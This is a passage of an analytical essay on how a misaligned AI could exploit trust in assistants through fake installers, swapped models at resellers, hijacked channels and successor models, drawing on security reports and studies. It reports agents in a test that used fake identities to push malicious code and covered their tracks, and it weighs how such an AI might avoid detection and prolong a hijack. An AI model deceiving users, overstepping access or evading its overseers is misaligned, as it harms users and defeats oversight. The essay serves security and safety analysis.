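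In this case, Bacharach and Gambetta's condition that a sign be hard to forge is not enough. The sign must also be firmly attached to the thing people are judging. The signature on the OpenAI program was valid, but it authenticated only that program. Victims, if they looked at it at all, took it to cover the whole download. Eli Smadja, Check Point's head of research, says in ITPro's *Hackers are using GitHub to push fake ChatGPT and Claude apps* that criminals can "attack the trust surrounding AI without ever attacking the AI itself".

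The observed damage was modest. Yoba installed a cryptocurrency miner on the victim's computer and paused it while the victim was at the keyboard. But the attackers could have used the same loader to deliver any other program, so Check Point advised companies to treat an infection as a broader break-in.

### Trust or popularity

All these attackers needed a name that people were looking for, but it is less clear whether they needed one that people trusted. Kaspersky's release on the 92,000 attacks refers to "trusted brands", whereas Shivam, in *Fake ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini apps now used as bait for malware attacks*, attributes the same figures to the popularity of AI. TechRadar's *A new cybercrime campaign uses fake AI apps with real-sounding names* describes the people Yoba caught as curious to try the newest tools. The counts cannot show whether trust was necessary, because the leading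 assistants are both popular and widely trusted.

Some details suggest that attackers chose these names for their popularity rather than for the trust people placed in them. Help Net Security's *Fake ChatGPT and Claude installers on GitHub are dropping Deno RAT malware* (2026) describes a campaign, uncovered by the security company Malwarebytes, in which attackers faked ChatGPT and Claude alongside music software such as AutoTune and Ableton Live. They seem to have chosen whatever people wanted to download. An earlier version of Yoba probably used the coding tool Cursor as its lure. The name GPT-6 Astra was too new for many people to have relied on that model for long, although they may well have trusted OpenAI.

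Most people who search for an assistant's app do not have it yet, so they rely on what they have heard from others rather than on their own experience of good service. Trust built over years of use matters less often, for instance when a user changes phones or receives a message that appears to come from her assistant. Fake installers are therefore better evidence about an assistant's reputation than about established trust.

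Trust probably matters more at the next step. Yoba could continue only with administrator rights, which give a program control of the whole computer. A famous name might not be enough to persuade a person to grant these rights if she doesn't trust it. But the published accounts do not give the share of people who granted them.

Separating the effect of trust from that of familiarity would require data on how many people saw each fake and how many installed it, for brands that were equally well known but not equally trusted. ChatGPT's 49 per cent means little unless we know what share of the people looking for an AI app at the time wanted ChatGPT. An experiment could do better by giving volunteers good service from one assistant and mediocre service from another, making both names equally familiar, and then testing which harmless imitation they accept more readily.

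Good service makes an assistant both trusted and popular, so a successful benign AI leaves a name worth copying whichever of the two attracts people. The distinction matters less to a later misaligned AI than to the remedy. If people are drawn mainly by popularity, much of the name's appeal would remain even if they were taught to be warier of AI, because people often download things they are only curious about.

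### When the model itself is the fake

An app with a copied icon imitates an assistant's appearance. A seller can also lie about which model is running underneath, which hardly anyone checks. Programmers usually reach a model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Some developers charge high prices for API access or do not offer it in certain countries, so some customers buy it from resellers instead.

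Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", third-party services that sell access to well-known models through an undisclosed route. Starting from the code that accompanied papers at two large conferences, they identified 17 such services in 187 research papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17. The researchers then tested eight models at each of three popular services, for a total of 24 endpoints (separately addressed connections).

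The researchers used a fingerprinting program called LLMmap to identify the model behind each endpoint. It sends a fixed set of questions, turns the replies into a point in a mathematical space, and finds the reference model whose point is nearest. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83 per cent) matched a model other than the one advertised. Three more matched the right model, but at an unusually large distance.

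| Sold as | Nearest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open model | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which lacks the reasoning mode | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324, from the same family | 1 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash, a newer model | 2 |
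| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 |

The first four rows look like cases of a seller charging for an expensive model and supplying a cheap one. The last three do not, since a dishonest seller would be unlikely to supply a better model than the customer paid for. The four endpoints in those rows may reflect careless labelling or the difficulty of telling closely related models apart.

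A fingerprint mismatch is evidence that a model was swapped, but not proof, because fingerprinting is probabilistic. To measure the error rate, Zhang and colleagues built six endpoints, three honest and three with swapped models. LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones in 3 per cent of trials and missed the swapped ones in 5 per cent. At that false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce fewer than one mismatch on average, so chance alone does not explain eleven. The conclusion is weaker for a single endpoint. If 100 of 1,000 endpoints had swapped models, the test would flag 95 of them and 27 of the 900 honest ones, so more than a fifth of the alarms would be false. Real resellers may also do things the test endpoints did not, such as adding hidden instructions to each request, which could change a genuine model's replies.

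A mismatch between the label and the fingerprint also does not show that anyone meant to deceive. Eleven of the 17 services ran on open-source software, or software derived from it, that collects access to many models and routes requests among them. A supplier might be cheating the operator, or the operator might have set up the routing badly. Zhang and colleagues call the mismatch a "deceptive model claim" but state that this does not establish the operator's intent. They also decline to extend their findings to the 14 services they did not test.

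In the same audit, Qwen2.5-7B, the small model that seemed to stand in for GPT-4o-mini at one reseller, scored 42.93 per cent on a test of difficult science questions, against 44.61 per cent for the real GPT-4o-mini. On competition mathematics it scored 3.33 per cent, against 14.44 per cent. A customer with moderately hard questions would not have noticed the difference. An impostor, such as one replacing the woman's assistant, may only have to be as good as the original at what its user usually asks.

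An endpoint can also match a model's fingerprint and still perform worse than the official service. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 83.82 per cent of medical examination questions correctly through Google's own API, but only about 37 per cent through each of the three resellers, although all three endpoints matched the model's fingerprint. The researchers could not determine why. Someone who trusted the resellers' answers because of Google's name would have been relying on a record that the resellers' services did not match.

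A reseller impersonates a model only when he supplies a different system under its name. One who secretly passes every request to the real GPT-5 may be breaking OpenAI's rules, but he is not impersonating it. Unlike the woman with the phone, a reseller's customers can know that they are buying from an unofficial source. They extend their trust in the model to a seller who has given them no reason to trust him.

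### From criminals to a misaligned AI

The attackers in the fake-app cases were apparently people. In its own work, Sophos found no confirmed case of an AI agent conducting an attack with minimal human involvement. The closest evidence of an AI deceiving on its own initiative comes from a test that went wrong at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models.

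In July 2026, AISI tested agents based on seven models on a cybersecurity challenge, in a total of 122 runs. In 10 of them, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created several fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent in public, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

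AISI's tests support only limited conclusions. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the rules, although agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed. According to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The 19 actions were not independent, since most came from one sustained effort and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but it was using unintended means to pursue the task it had been given, which differs from pursuing lasting aims of its own.

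The agent also invented people rather than posing as a trusted AI. These people could exert pressure but had no record of past service, so their failure is weak evidence of how a maintainer would respond to what looked like an assistant he had used for years. The case does show that an AI can choose to use false identities as a means to an end without being specifically instructed to. An AI that does so may find it easier to copy a known name than to build a reputation for a new one.

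The fake-app cases tell us more about what users click on than about how a misaligned AI would attack. Criminals' malware behaves in ways that security software can recognise. Sophos credits its successes in the impersonation cases to this conventional detection, which did not depend on the AI branding. A misaligned AI that posed as an assistant might evade such software, because it could do harm through its answers without installing anything.

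A misaligned AI may also have more to lose from exposure than a criminal, who can replace a fake page the next day. If exposure led a developer to discover that one of its models was misaligned, the developer could shut that model down or retrain it. F in the game above would then be large, and even imperfect checks might deter the AI. Fake apps are also likely to be noticed, because the companies whose names they carry have good reason to look for them. Such an AI might prefer a trusted identity that it doesn't have to imitate. But if nobody could trace a fake back to the system that made it, F would be small, and the AI would be in much the same position as the criminal.

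Unlike most users, the maintainer in the AISI case could read the code and judge it himself, without deciding whether the people who praised it were real. The woman with the phone can check her payments in the same way, but for medical advice she depends on knowing which system is giving it.

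## Hijacked accounts, apps and other genuine channels

A thief who takes over the account of the woman's assistant does not need to copy its name or icon. His messages reach her through the genuine app she has used for two years, and he can read the same mailbox and pay the same payees as the assistant could.

Her usual precautions do not help her much here. When she checks a web address, a sender's name or a digital signature, she is looking for authentication, proof that a message, program or model comes from the source it claims. The check can confirm that a message came through the real account but not who controlled the account at the time, so a thief with the password passes it as easily as the assistant does.

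In a hypothetical set of 10,000 messages sent in the assistant's name, 9,900 are honest, 90 come from lookalike accounts and 10 come from a hijacker using the real account. A perfect check of the sending account removes the 90 fakes and cuts the share of hostile messages from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000. Even a stricter check of this kind wouldn't remove the hijacker's 10, because they come from the real account.

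The check may even help the hijacker, because people relax after making it. If they accept 10 per cent of unchecked requests and 40 per cent of those that pass, the hijacker gets four of his ten requests accepted instead of one. The check protects people only from impostors, but they are still better off making it, since without it they would have accepted ten hostile requests in all.

### A hostile product on the real ChatGPT site

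A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has personalised with instructions, files and tools and other people can open on the ChatGPT website. In September 2026, attackers published one called "Plus 5.6". According to Keverenge (2026), in *A real ChatGPT page is being used to trick people*, the attackers chose the name to sound like an official OpenAI model.

SC Media's *Malicious ChatGPT Custom GPTs lead to ClickFix attack* describes a malicious custom GPT called Plus 5.6. People who searched Google for "chatgpt" saw a sponsored link to it above the ordinary results. Whatever they typed to it, Plus 5.6 replied that ChatGPT was having availability problems and gave them a link to a "backup domain". The link led to a Google Sites page that looked like a routine security check and told visitors to copy a command and run it on their computers. Security researchers call this trick ClickFix,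 because victims run the harmful command themselves, believing they are fixing something. The command installed a remote access trojan, a program that lets an attacker search the victim's files, watch their screen and use their camera.

This may not count as hijacking, since nobody broke into OpenAI or stole a user's account. OpenAI invites outsiders to publish custom GPTs, so in a narrow sense the attackers were the rightful operators of their page. The name Plus 5.6 was plainly impersonation, although ETV Bharat's *Hackers Exploit ChatGPT Custom GPTs In ClickFix Malware Attacks* (2026) adds that the page attributed the GPT to a "community builder", which an attentive visitor could have noticed.

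But the address belonged to OpenAI, and the attackers used it to reach OpenAI's users in what looked like OpenAI's name. That makes it a hijacked channel, because the definition covers a channel that someone else *uses* as well as one that someone else controls. Plus 5.6 was therefore an impersonated product on a hijacked address. The attackers gained less than the thief who steals the woman's account, because the address gave them a user's belief in ChatGPT but not the permissions the user had granted it. This is probably why they had to send people to another site and persuade them to run a command.

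The security company Huntress, which investigated the campaign, responded to at least 40 incidents involving the Google Sites address. Help Net Security's *Malicious Custom GPT on chatgpt.com lures users into installing a RAT* (2026) reports that Huntress confirmed the custom GPT as the starting point in only two of them. The other victims may have reached the page another way, so the 40 incidents do not measure how well the ChatGPT address worked as bait.

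Other attackers have used the pages on which AI companies let users share their work. Huntress' *The AI Attack Surface* describes three kinds of bait from about nine months of cases:

- A page made with Claude and published on the real Claude site imitated the download page for Claude's desktop app. The campaign hit more than 29 organisations in July 2026.
- A shared Claude conversation posed as an installation guide from Apple Support and told the reader to paste in a command.
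- Shared ChatGPT and Grok conversations appeared high in the search results for advice on freeing disk space on a Mac. The "advice" installed a program that steals data.

The ChatGPT and Grok conversations are the most relevant to established trust because the victims wanted an answer rather than an app. They apparently mistook the instructions for ordinary chatbot advice, but an attacker had steered a conversation to a harmful "fix" and then published it.

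Anthropic labels every page of the first kind "Content is user-generated and unverified." The label was accurate, but more than 29 organisations still had incidents, and nobody knows how many visitors read the label and left.

An attack hosted at a genuine address can fool even a careful user. Security Boulevard's *Threat Actors Abuse ChatGPT Chats to Host Fake Outage Page, Deliver Malware* (2026) describes a shared ChatGPT page that displayed a false outage notice and a download button, and quotes an analyst saying that someone who checks the address before clicking "will see nothing suspicious". Over three campaigns against Mac users, Sophos saw the bait shift from lookalike download sites to shared conversations on the real ChatGPT site.

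That shift suggests that a genuine address is useful to attackers, but people's trust may not be the main reason. Many companies use software that blocks websites with a bad reputation, and hardly any of them would block ChatGPT. eWeek's *ChatGPT Share Links Abused Through Real OpenAI URLs* mentions this advantage and stresses that the attackers had not breached OpenAI. An attacker who cared only about getting past the software would choose a genuine address, as would one who wanted to exploit users' trust.

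Attackers can also reach a user through her own assistant, without a shared page. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) describes a weakness that the security company Permiso disclosed in May 2026. An attacker hides text in a web page, and when someone asks ChatGPT to summarise the page, the attacker's links or false warnings can appear in the answer. The ChatGPT site, the account and the model are all genuine, and only some of the words come from an outsider. The user asked for the summary, so she has less reason to be wary than someone who follows an advertisement. Permiso described a possible attack, which is not evidence that anyone had carried it out.

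### Phishing from a colleague's account

The best figures on what hijackers achieve with a trusted account come from email. Phishing means sending a deceptive message to get a password, a payment or access to a computer. In *lateral* phishing, the attacker sends the message from a real account they have taken over, usually to the owner's colleagues and contacts.

Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, examined 113 million emails that employees of 92 organisations sent between April and October 2018. The organisations were customers of Barracuda Networks, a security company that took part in the research. Users and administrators reported most of the attacks in the data, and a detection program written by the researchers found the rest.

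| What Ho and colleagues counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Hijacked accounts that sent phishing emails | 154 |
| Organisations with at least one such account | 33 |
| Distinct phishing emails | 1,902 |
| Recipients | 101,276 |
| Recipients in the same organisation as the hijacked account | 41,740 |
| Hijackers who took over at least one more account | 17 |
| Further accounts they took over | 23 |

Ho and colleagues could not see directly whether an attack had succeeded, so they inferred it. If Bob received a phishing email from Alice's account and his account later sent closely related phishing emails, they counted his account as taken over through hers. In most cases, the second attack had to follow the first within two days. By this method, at least 11 per cent of the hijackers took over another account.

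The 11 per cent is a share of attackers, not of emails sent or people contacted. Seventeen of the 154 hijackers succeeded at least once, and nearly all of them wrote to more than a hundred people. Among fellow employees, 23 of 41,740 recipients lost their accounts, or about one in 1,800. Ho and colleagues give a median of one new account for every 542 fellow employees contacted, which presumably covers only the successful hijackers, since the median for all 154 would be zero. The most efficient hijacker gained one account for every 26 fellow employees contacted.

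These rates are probably too low, because the method misses victims in other organisations and anyone who gave away a password but whose account the attacker did not then use to send phishing emails. Even so, they are a useful corrective to the 40 per cent acceptance rate in the invented example of the trusted assistant. People may accept 40 per cent of an assistant's ordinary requests and still reject nearly every crude request that a hijacker makes in its name.

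The requests were crude. Most cited a shared document or a problem with the recipient's account. Only 13 of 180 incidents used material specific to the recipient or organisation, and only three addressed recipients by name. The hijackers could have read the owner's old emails and written something convincing, but few seem to have thought it worth the effort. Many hijackers also ignored the owner's relationships. Sixty-three wrote mainly to people with no close connection to the account, and 39 wrote to colleagues throughout the organisation. Only 44 wrote to a large share of the people the owner had recently emailed.

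Ho and colleagues say that a hijacker benefits from the trust of both people and email filters, but they did not compare his results with those of a stranger who sent the same message. Such attacks therefore don't prove that people trust a colleague's account more than a stranger's. Comparing success rates would not isolate the effect of people's trust either, because filters stop more of the strangers' emails and strangers write to different people about different things. To isolate it, an experiment would have to deliver the same harmless test message to randomly chosen employees, with half receiving it from a colleague's account and half from an unknown account, and with the filters switched off for both groups.

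Of the 154 hijacked accounts, 107 received at least one reply from a recipient, and 27 of those hijackers answered with reassurance, sometimes only a line confirming that they had sent the email. A recipient who doubted a message and asked the sender whether it was real was asking the hijacker. A user who asked a hijacked assistant whether it was still the assistant she knew would face the same problem. Three quarters of the hijackers who received replies sent no reassurance, perhaps because writing to each doubter takes time. An AI that controlled a trusted channel could answer every doubter at once, in the manner each was used to, and could write the tailored messages that the human hijackers did not bother to write.

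The woman's assistant would also be a good starting point for lateral phishing, because she has allowed it to send email in her name. Whoever hijacked it could write to her sister and her colleagues, who may never have used the assistant and would think the message came from her.

### Stealing the keys: Twitter and axios

On 15 July 2020, hijackers took over the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Bill Gates, Elon Musk, Kim Kardashian West and several cryptocurrency companies, and used them to promise to double any bitcoin people sent. New York's Department of Financial Services published a report on the incident that October. According to the National Law Review's summary, a 17-year-old led the group, and the fraud brought in more than $118,000.

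That is a modest sum for a message from the accounts of some of the best-known people in the world. One reason may be that people trust a source only on particular matters. Someone who believes what Obama writes about politics need not believe that he is giving away bitcoin. The message was also public, so anyone who recognised it as a fraud could warn everyone else. A private request that suited the account would avoid both problems, and a personal assistant is well placed to make such a request.

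According to FX News Group's *Investigation into Twitter hack targeting crypto firms*, the hijackers telephoned Twitter employees, claimed to be from the company's IT department, and tricked four of them into giving up their login details. Those employees' misplaced trust exposed everyone who trusted the hijacked accounts. Readers could not have prevented this, however carefully they checked, because the deception took place inside Twitter.

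A similar deception preceded the hijacking of axios in March 2026. Axios is free software that programmers download from npm, a public registry of such packages, and build into their own programs to fetch data over the internet. Openwall (2026), a security project, reproduces part of the lead maintainer's account on its mailing list. Attackers deceived him using, among other things, a fake Slack workspace and an online meeting, infected his computer, and so obtained the login details for his npm account.

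They used the account to publish two malicious versions of axios. Each added a component that had a name similar to that of a well-known package and installed a remote access trojan. Datadog Security Labs' *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (2026) puts the attack between 00:21 and 03:25 UTC on 31 March, after which npm removed both versions.

A programmer who uses Axios trusts its maintainer out of routine, without deciding again each day. Her tools often fetch the latest version automatically and accept it because it comes from the right account on the right registry. She agreed to this long ago, much as the woman gave her assistant standing permission to pay known payees, so a hijacker doesn't need anyone's agreement.

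The axios attackers also had to steal their access, whereas whoever planted a back door in the software XZ Utils had earned a maintainer's position through long and useful work. When access is stolen, its rightful owner can notice and object.

### A security chatbot with a swapped model

None of these cases involved an AI assistant that had served its users well and then began to harm them. In the closest experiment, Lit and colleagues replaced a sound chatbot with a corrupted one without telling its users.

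The researchers recruited 15 people who knew Windows but were not security professionals. They told the participants to imagine that a company had hired them to work from home and sent them a new laptop, along with a chatbot trained to give security advice. Each participant used the chatbot to complete five tasks on a simulated Windows computer. The participants believed they were testing how useful the chatbot was, and they had no internet access to check its answers.

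Two versions of Llama 3.2, a freely available language model, produced the answers. The researchers had trained one to give correct advice on the five topics and the other to give harmful advice with plausible reasons, such as the claim that modern practice no longer requires long passwords. The benign model answered during the first three tasks and the adversarial model during the last two. The name, screen and chat style stayed the same. Every task started a new conversation, so a break between answers would not have revealed the swap.

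Lit and colleagues report that eight participants followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it, but also that participants completed 16 of the 30 affected tasks in the harmful way. These figures conflict, because eight people with two tasks each account for 16, and the other four should add at least four more. The count of 16 may leave out tasks that participants said they had not finished. The sample is also very small. If eight of the 15 participants followed all the advice, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that share is about 30 to 75 per cent.

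After each task, participants rated how trustworthy the instructions were. The table gives the ratings for the adversarial model, with the most widely distrusted advice first.

| Task | Harmful advice | Trusted | Distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen lock | Switch it off, or set the longest possible delay | 1 | 5 |
| Encryption | Leave the work laptop's drive unencrypted | 1 | 4 |
| Password | Use three or four characters, or a familiar name | 2 | 3 |
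| Firewall | Open two network ports to incoming traffic | 3 | 3 |
| Antivirus | Run several antivirus programs at once | 4 | 2 |

People resisted the advice that conflicted with something they already understood. They didn't need technical knowledge to see that a stranger could read an unlocked screen. The antivirus advice was equally wrong, but it fitted the reasonable idea that two defences are better than one. Those who rejected it did so mostly because they had learned otherwise. Few participants knew what a network port was, so they had nothing to compare the firewall advice with.

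Some of the suspicion on the screen lock task has nothing to do with the swap. Five participants also distrusted the benign model's advice on screen locks, while three trusted it. The benign model had invented reasons for delays of half an hour or more, which the researchers had not intended.

Distrust often did not stop people. Participants distrusted the adversarial model in 17 of 28 ratings, yet they carried out the harmful advice in more than half of the tasks. One opened the two ports on the chatbot's advice, but said at the end that a chatbot could not be trusted to help an average person secure a computer. Another had little confidence in the firewall instructions but did not know what else to do. In Mayer and colleagues' terms, these people took a risk without the trust that should have come first. A hijacker may therefore need less trust than the pre-emption model assumes if the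 user has no other source of help.

Participants also judged the chatbot by the wrong evidence. Their ratings rose when it correctly told them where to find a Windows setting and fell when its directions failed. One participant lost all trust in it because she had tried to follow correct directions in the wrong program. The adversarial model's directions were mostly accurate, which lent credibility to its harmful advice. A misaligned AI could easily do the same, because giving accurate directions wouldn't hinder its aims. No participant reported suspecting that the chatbot had been tampered with, not even those who noticed that its last answers were worse.

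The experiment can't show that the three good tasks led participants to follow the bad advice. Lit and colleagues rotated the order of the tasks, but all 15 participants used the benign model first, so there was no comparison group that started with the adversarial one. Participants might have followed the bad advice just as readily on the first task, because their supposed employer had supplied the chatbot, because researchers were watching, or because they had no other way to finish. Lit and colleagues themselves say that participants may have built up enough trust to excuse bad advice, or may have ignored the chatbot's record and judged each answer afresh.

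A better experiment would randomly assign people either to three good tasks followed by two bad ones, or to the same two bad ones at the start. It would also need to be much larger, with roughly 90 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even a large effect, such as good service raising the share who follow all the bad advice from 33 to 53 per cent. Even a clear result would probably understate the effect of established trust, because three tasks in one afternoon are a poor substitute for two years with an assistant.

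### How much harm a short hijack allows

Hijacks tend to be short because the channel's rightful owner usually wants it back. The owner may discover the hijack by finding a message he did not send, receiving a complaint, or being unable to log in. The malicious versions of axios were available for three hours. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, notes that the break-in at Twitter and the takeovers all happened within 24 hours. Campaigns like Plus 5.6 often last only hours or days before the AI company removes the page.

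Known cases make hijacks look shorter than they are, because undiscovered ones do not appear in any list. Some hijackers also work to delay discovery. In the data of Ho and colleagues, 30 of the 154 hijackers deleted their phishing emails or the replies within seconds, so that the owner would not see them. Most of the 154 sent their messages during the owner's working hours, when they looked least odd. According to United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon*, the axios attackers replaced the email address on the maintainer's account with one of their own. This could have made it harder for him to regain control.

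An attack through a widely used channel can reach many computers in three hours. Estimates of axios downloads range from more than 3 million a week (Datadog) to about 100 million (United Nations University). If downloads were spread evenly over the week, between about 55,000 and 1.8 million would have happened during the attack. These are upper limits on malicious downloads, because many projects are set to install a particular older version. NVISO's *The Axios npm supply chain incident* reports several affected systems among the company's customers, mostly programmers' computers.

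Removing the packages did not clean the computers that had already installed the trojan. Ending a hijack limits only the harm that depends on continued access. It does not undo a payment to a stranger, the copying of a mailbox or the theft of a second password. Shai-Hulud, a self-copying program that struck npm in September 2025, spread from one stolen maintainer account to more than 500 packages, as VentureBeat reports. As it spread, it collected the login details it needed for the next package. The owner of the first account could have recovered it within the hour without stopping the spread.

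Suppose each of a hijacker's hostile acts has an independent chance d of leading to his discovery. He can expect to carry out 1/d acts by the time he is caught, and his chance of completing k acts unnoticed is (1 − d)ᵏ. If d is 1 per cent, he can expect to carry out 100 acts, and he has a 90 per cent chance of completing ten unnoticed. Spreading those ten over a year instead of an hour doesn't change that chance, so a patient hijacker who chooses his targets well may hold a channel for a long time.

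Time does matter if the owner can discover the hijack by other means, such as a routine review of who has logged in. Suppose such a review also has a 5 per cent chance each day of exposing the hijacker. His chance of lasting 30 days is then about 21 per cent even if he does nothing, so he has good reason to act quickly. Frequent checks by the owner therefore push hijackers towards fast, visible attacks like the one on axios, while hijackers have more reason to be patient if the owner relies on victims' complaints.

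Established trust can lower d. A user whom an assistant has served well for two years may dismiss a strange answer as an ordinary mistake, as several of Lit and colleagues' participants did after only three tasks. If trust halves the chance that a victim reports something, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200, the hijacker gets twice as many acts. But people who know an assistant well may notice sooner when its manner or judgement changes, which would raise d. The published cases do not show which effect is larger.

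### AI agents as hijackers

All the known attackers in the cases above were human. AI agents did enter real organisations' systems without authorisation in 2026, and Huntress refers to the best-known case, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Such incidents show that AI systems can do some of what a hijacker does, including getting past security. But breaking into a company doesn't necessarily give an agent control of the channel through which another AI serves its users. The agent may reach the company's files without being able to change what the assistant tells anyone, and its goal may have nothing to do with the users.

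A misaligned AI may also be able to hijack a channel without breaking in. Twitter's hijackers had to deceive four employees to get access that many people inside the company already had. An AI that writes software for the company behind an assistant, or runs its servers, might have similar access as part of its job. If it used that access to alter the assistant's answers, a review of logins would show only an authorised system.

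A misaligned AI would still have to hide from the assistant's operator. The makers of Plus 5.6 had a second custom GPT online two days after OpenAI removed the first, but exposure could set a misaligned AI back much further, whether it used a hijacked assistant or a fake app. It would therefore have good reason to avoid attacks that are easy to notice.

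## New models that inherit a trusted name, its users and its permissions

When a company replaces the model behind an assistant, nobody forges an icon or steals a password. The app on the woman's phone is still the real one, and the account still belongs to its rightful operator. If she asked the new model whether it was the assistant she had used for two years, it could say yes, because the company counts whichever model runs the app as the same assistant.

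Identity checks can't protect the user here. A digital signature correctly shows that the new model comes from the company, but she can still be wrong about its aims. In the earlier acceptance-rate model, that error helps a misaligned successor as much as if everyone mistook it for the old system.

The successor also takes over the permissions she gave the old model. If it starts work at midnight, by breakfast it may have read her new email, answered two messages in her name and paid a bill, before she has seen anything that would help her judge it. If the company announced the change, she would have a chance to reconsider, but she would probably take the announcement as good news, because new models are usually better at most things.

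### Reputation as an asset that changes hands

Economists have studied a similar problem in the sale of businesses. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) defines a seller's reputation as the information and beliefs buyers have about the seller's skill and behaviour. Buyers attach those beliefs to a name, so a new owner of the name can benefit from them without having earned them.

Tadelis (1999), in *What's in a Name?*, modelled firms whose only asset is a name that summarises their reputation, and whose customers cannot see when that name changes owner. In the model, names are always actively traded, and there is no equilibrium (a stable state where nobody gains by acting differently) in which only good owners buy good names. Hakenes and Peitz (2006), in *Observable Reputation Trading*, explain why. Bad owners have a strong interest in buying a reputation because, unlike good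 owners, they cannot build one from nothing.

Customers in such models do respond to performance. In a later version, *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, Tadelis (2001) found that reputations and the prices of names rise after a success and fall after a failure. Even so, better owners do not separate themselves from worse ones by buying the better names.

Users of an AI assistant often know that the model has changed, so the closer comparison may be a sale that customers can see. Hakenes and Peitz give the example of a German doctor who retires and sells the practice. Patients notice that a stranger is treating them, and they find out after one treatment whether the new doctor is good. In this model, good new doctors outbid bad ones for the best practices, so patients who stay are right to do so. *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names* (Deb, 2012) also finds that consumers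 keep trusting a reputable name when they see it change hands.

The two results differ because a good name is worth more to some owners than to others. The invented figures below show an owner's income over two years, with and without the name.

| Owner | Year 1, with and without the name | Year 2, with and without the name | What the name is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, and customers recognise quality quickly | 100 and 50 | 100 and 100 | 50 |
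| Bad, and customers excuse early failures under a good name | 100 and 50 | 70 and 20 | 100 |
| Good, but needs years to build up a clientele | 100 and 50 | 100 and 60 | 90 |
| Bad, and customers leave after one bad year | 100 and 50 | 20 and 20 | 50 |

The bad owner will pay more for the name in the first two rows, which resemble the market Tadelis described, while the good owner will pay more in the last two, which resemble the doctors' practices. Patients can trust a new doctor who buys a practice because bad doctors lose their patients too soon to recover the price.

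A misaligned AI could defeat that reasoning by behaving well in the second year too, since users would then conclude that the owner was good in every row of the table. Patients in the model learn a doctor's quality from one treatment, but users may learn nothing about an assistant's aims from a thousand correctly paid bills.

The developer also chooses which AI model inherits the name, rather than models bidding for it. The developer has more at stake than a retiring doctor, who can sell the name of a practice and leave, because it loses future income from the name if the new model harms people. This gives developers a reason to choose carefully, but they can reject a model only for faults they can detect.

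The old model's record is still some evidence about the new one, because the same company trained both. Suppose 1 per cent of a careful developer's models are misaligned, 20 per cent of a careless developer's are, and a developer is equally likely to be either. The chance that its next model is misaligned is then 10.5 per cent. If misalignment were always visible in a model's record, four good records in a row would make it more likely that the developer is careful and lower the chance for the fifth model to about 6.7 per cent. If misalignment were never visible, four good records would leave the chance at 10.5 per cent.

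There is a little evidence on how many people stay after a visible change of owner. Hakenes and Peitz cite a German guide for doctors that says 30 per cent of privately insured patients switch, on average, after a practice changes hands. About 70 per cent therefore stay with a doctor they did not choose. Publicly insured patients are less likely to switch. But the guide's figure does not distinguish patients who stay out of trust from those who stay for convenience, and some of the 30 per cent might have left anyway.

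### Updates that users can and cannot rely on

Even a successor with good aims can harm people who treat it as they treated the old model. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies people who receive recommendations from an AI and decide each time whether to follow them. With experience, these people learn where the AI is reliable. An update can make the AI more accurate overall but wrong in the cases they have stopped checking.

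Bansal and colleagues call an update *locally compatible* with a user if, wherever she trusted the old model and it recommended the right action, the new model recommends the right action too. In symbols, h₁ is the old model and h₂ the new one, m(x) means that the user trusts the AI on case x, and A(x, u) means that u is the right action in that case. The update is compatible if, for every x,

m(x) and A(x, h₁(x)) together imply A(x, h₂(x)).

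A *globally compatible* update meets a stricter condition, that the new model is right wherever the old one was, whether or not anyone trusted the old model there. Few real updates meet this condition perfectly, so Bansal and colleagues also define a compatibility score, which is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right.

Their example is a doctor whose AI predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. It is 95 per cent accurate, and after a year she has learned she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes its errors on the elderly. Suppose she has 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly, and she checks the AI's advice on all the younger ones and catches every error there.

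| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 200 elderly patients | 0 | 20 |
| Errors on 800 younger patients | 50 | 0 |
| Errors the doctor catches | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong decisions about patients | 0 | 20 |

The AI makes 30 fewer errors, yet wrong decisions rise from none to 20, because the 20 new errors all fall where the doctor relies on the AI without checking. She spends her time checking advice that no longer needs it. The compatibility score would not alarm anyone, because the new model is right about 930 of the 950 patients the old one was right about, or almost 98 per cent.

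Bansal and colleagues tested the effect in a game where paid online workers were each paired with an AI, Marvin, that labelled box-like objects as defective or not. The worker could accept Marvin's label, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or have the answer computed for no gain or loss. The researchers assigned the true labels at random, so workers couldn't learn to do the task without Marvin. They could learn only which objects Marvin tended to get wrong, such as those that were both blue and square.

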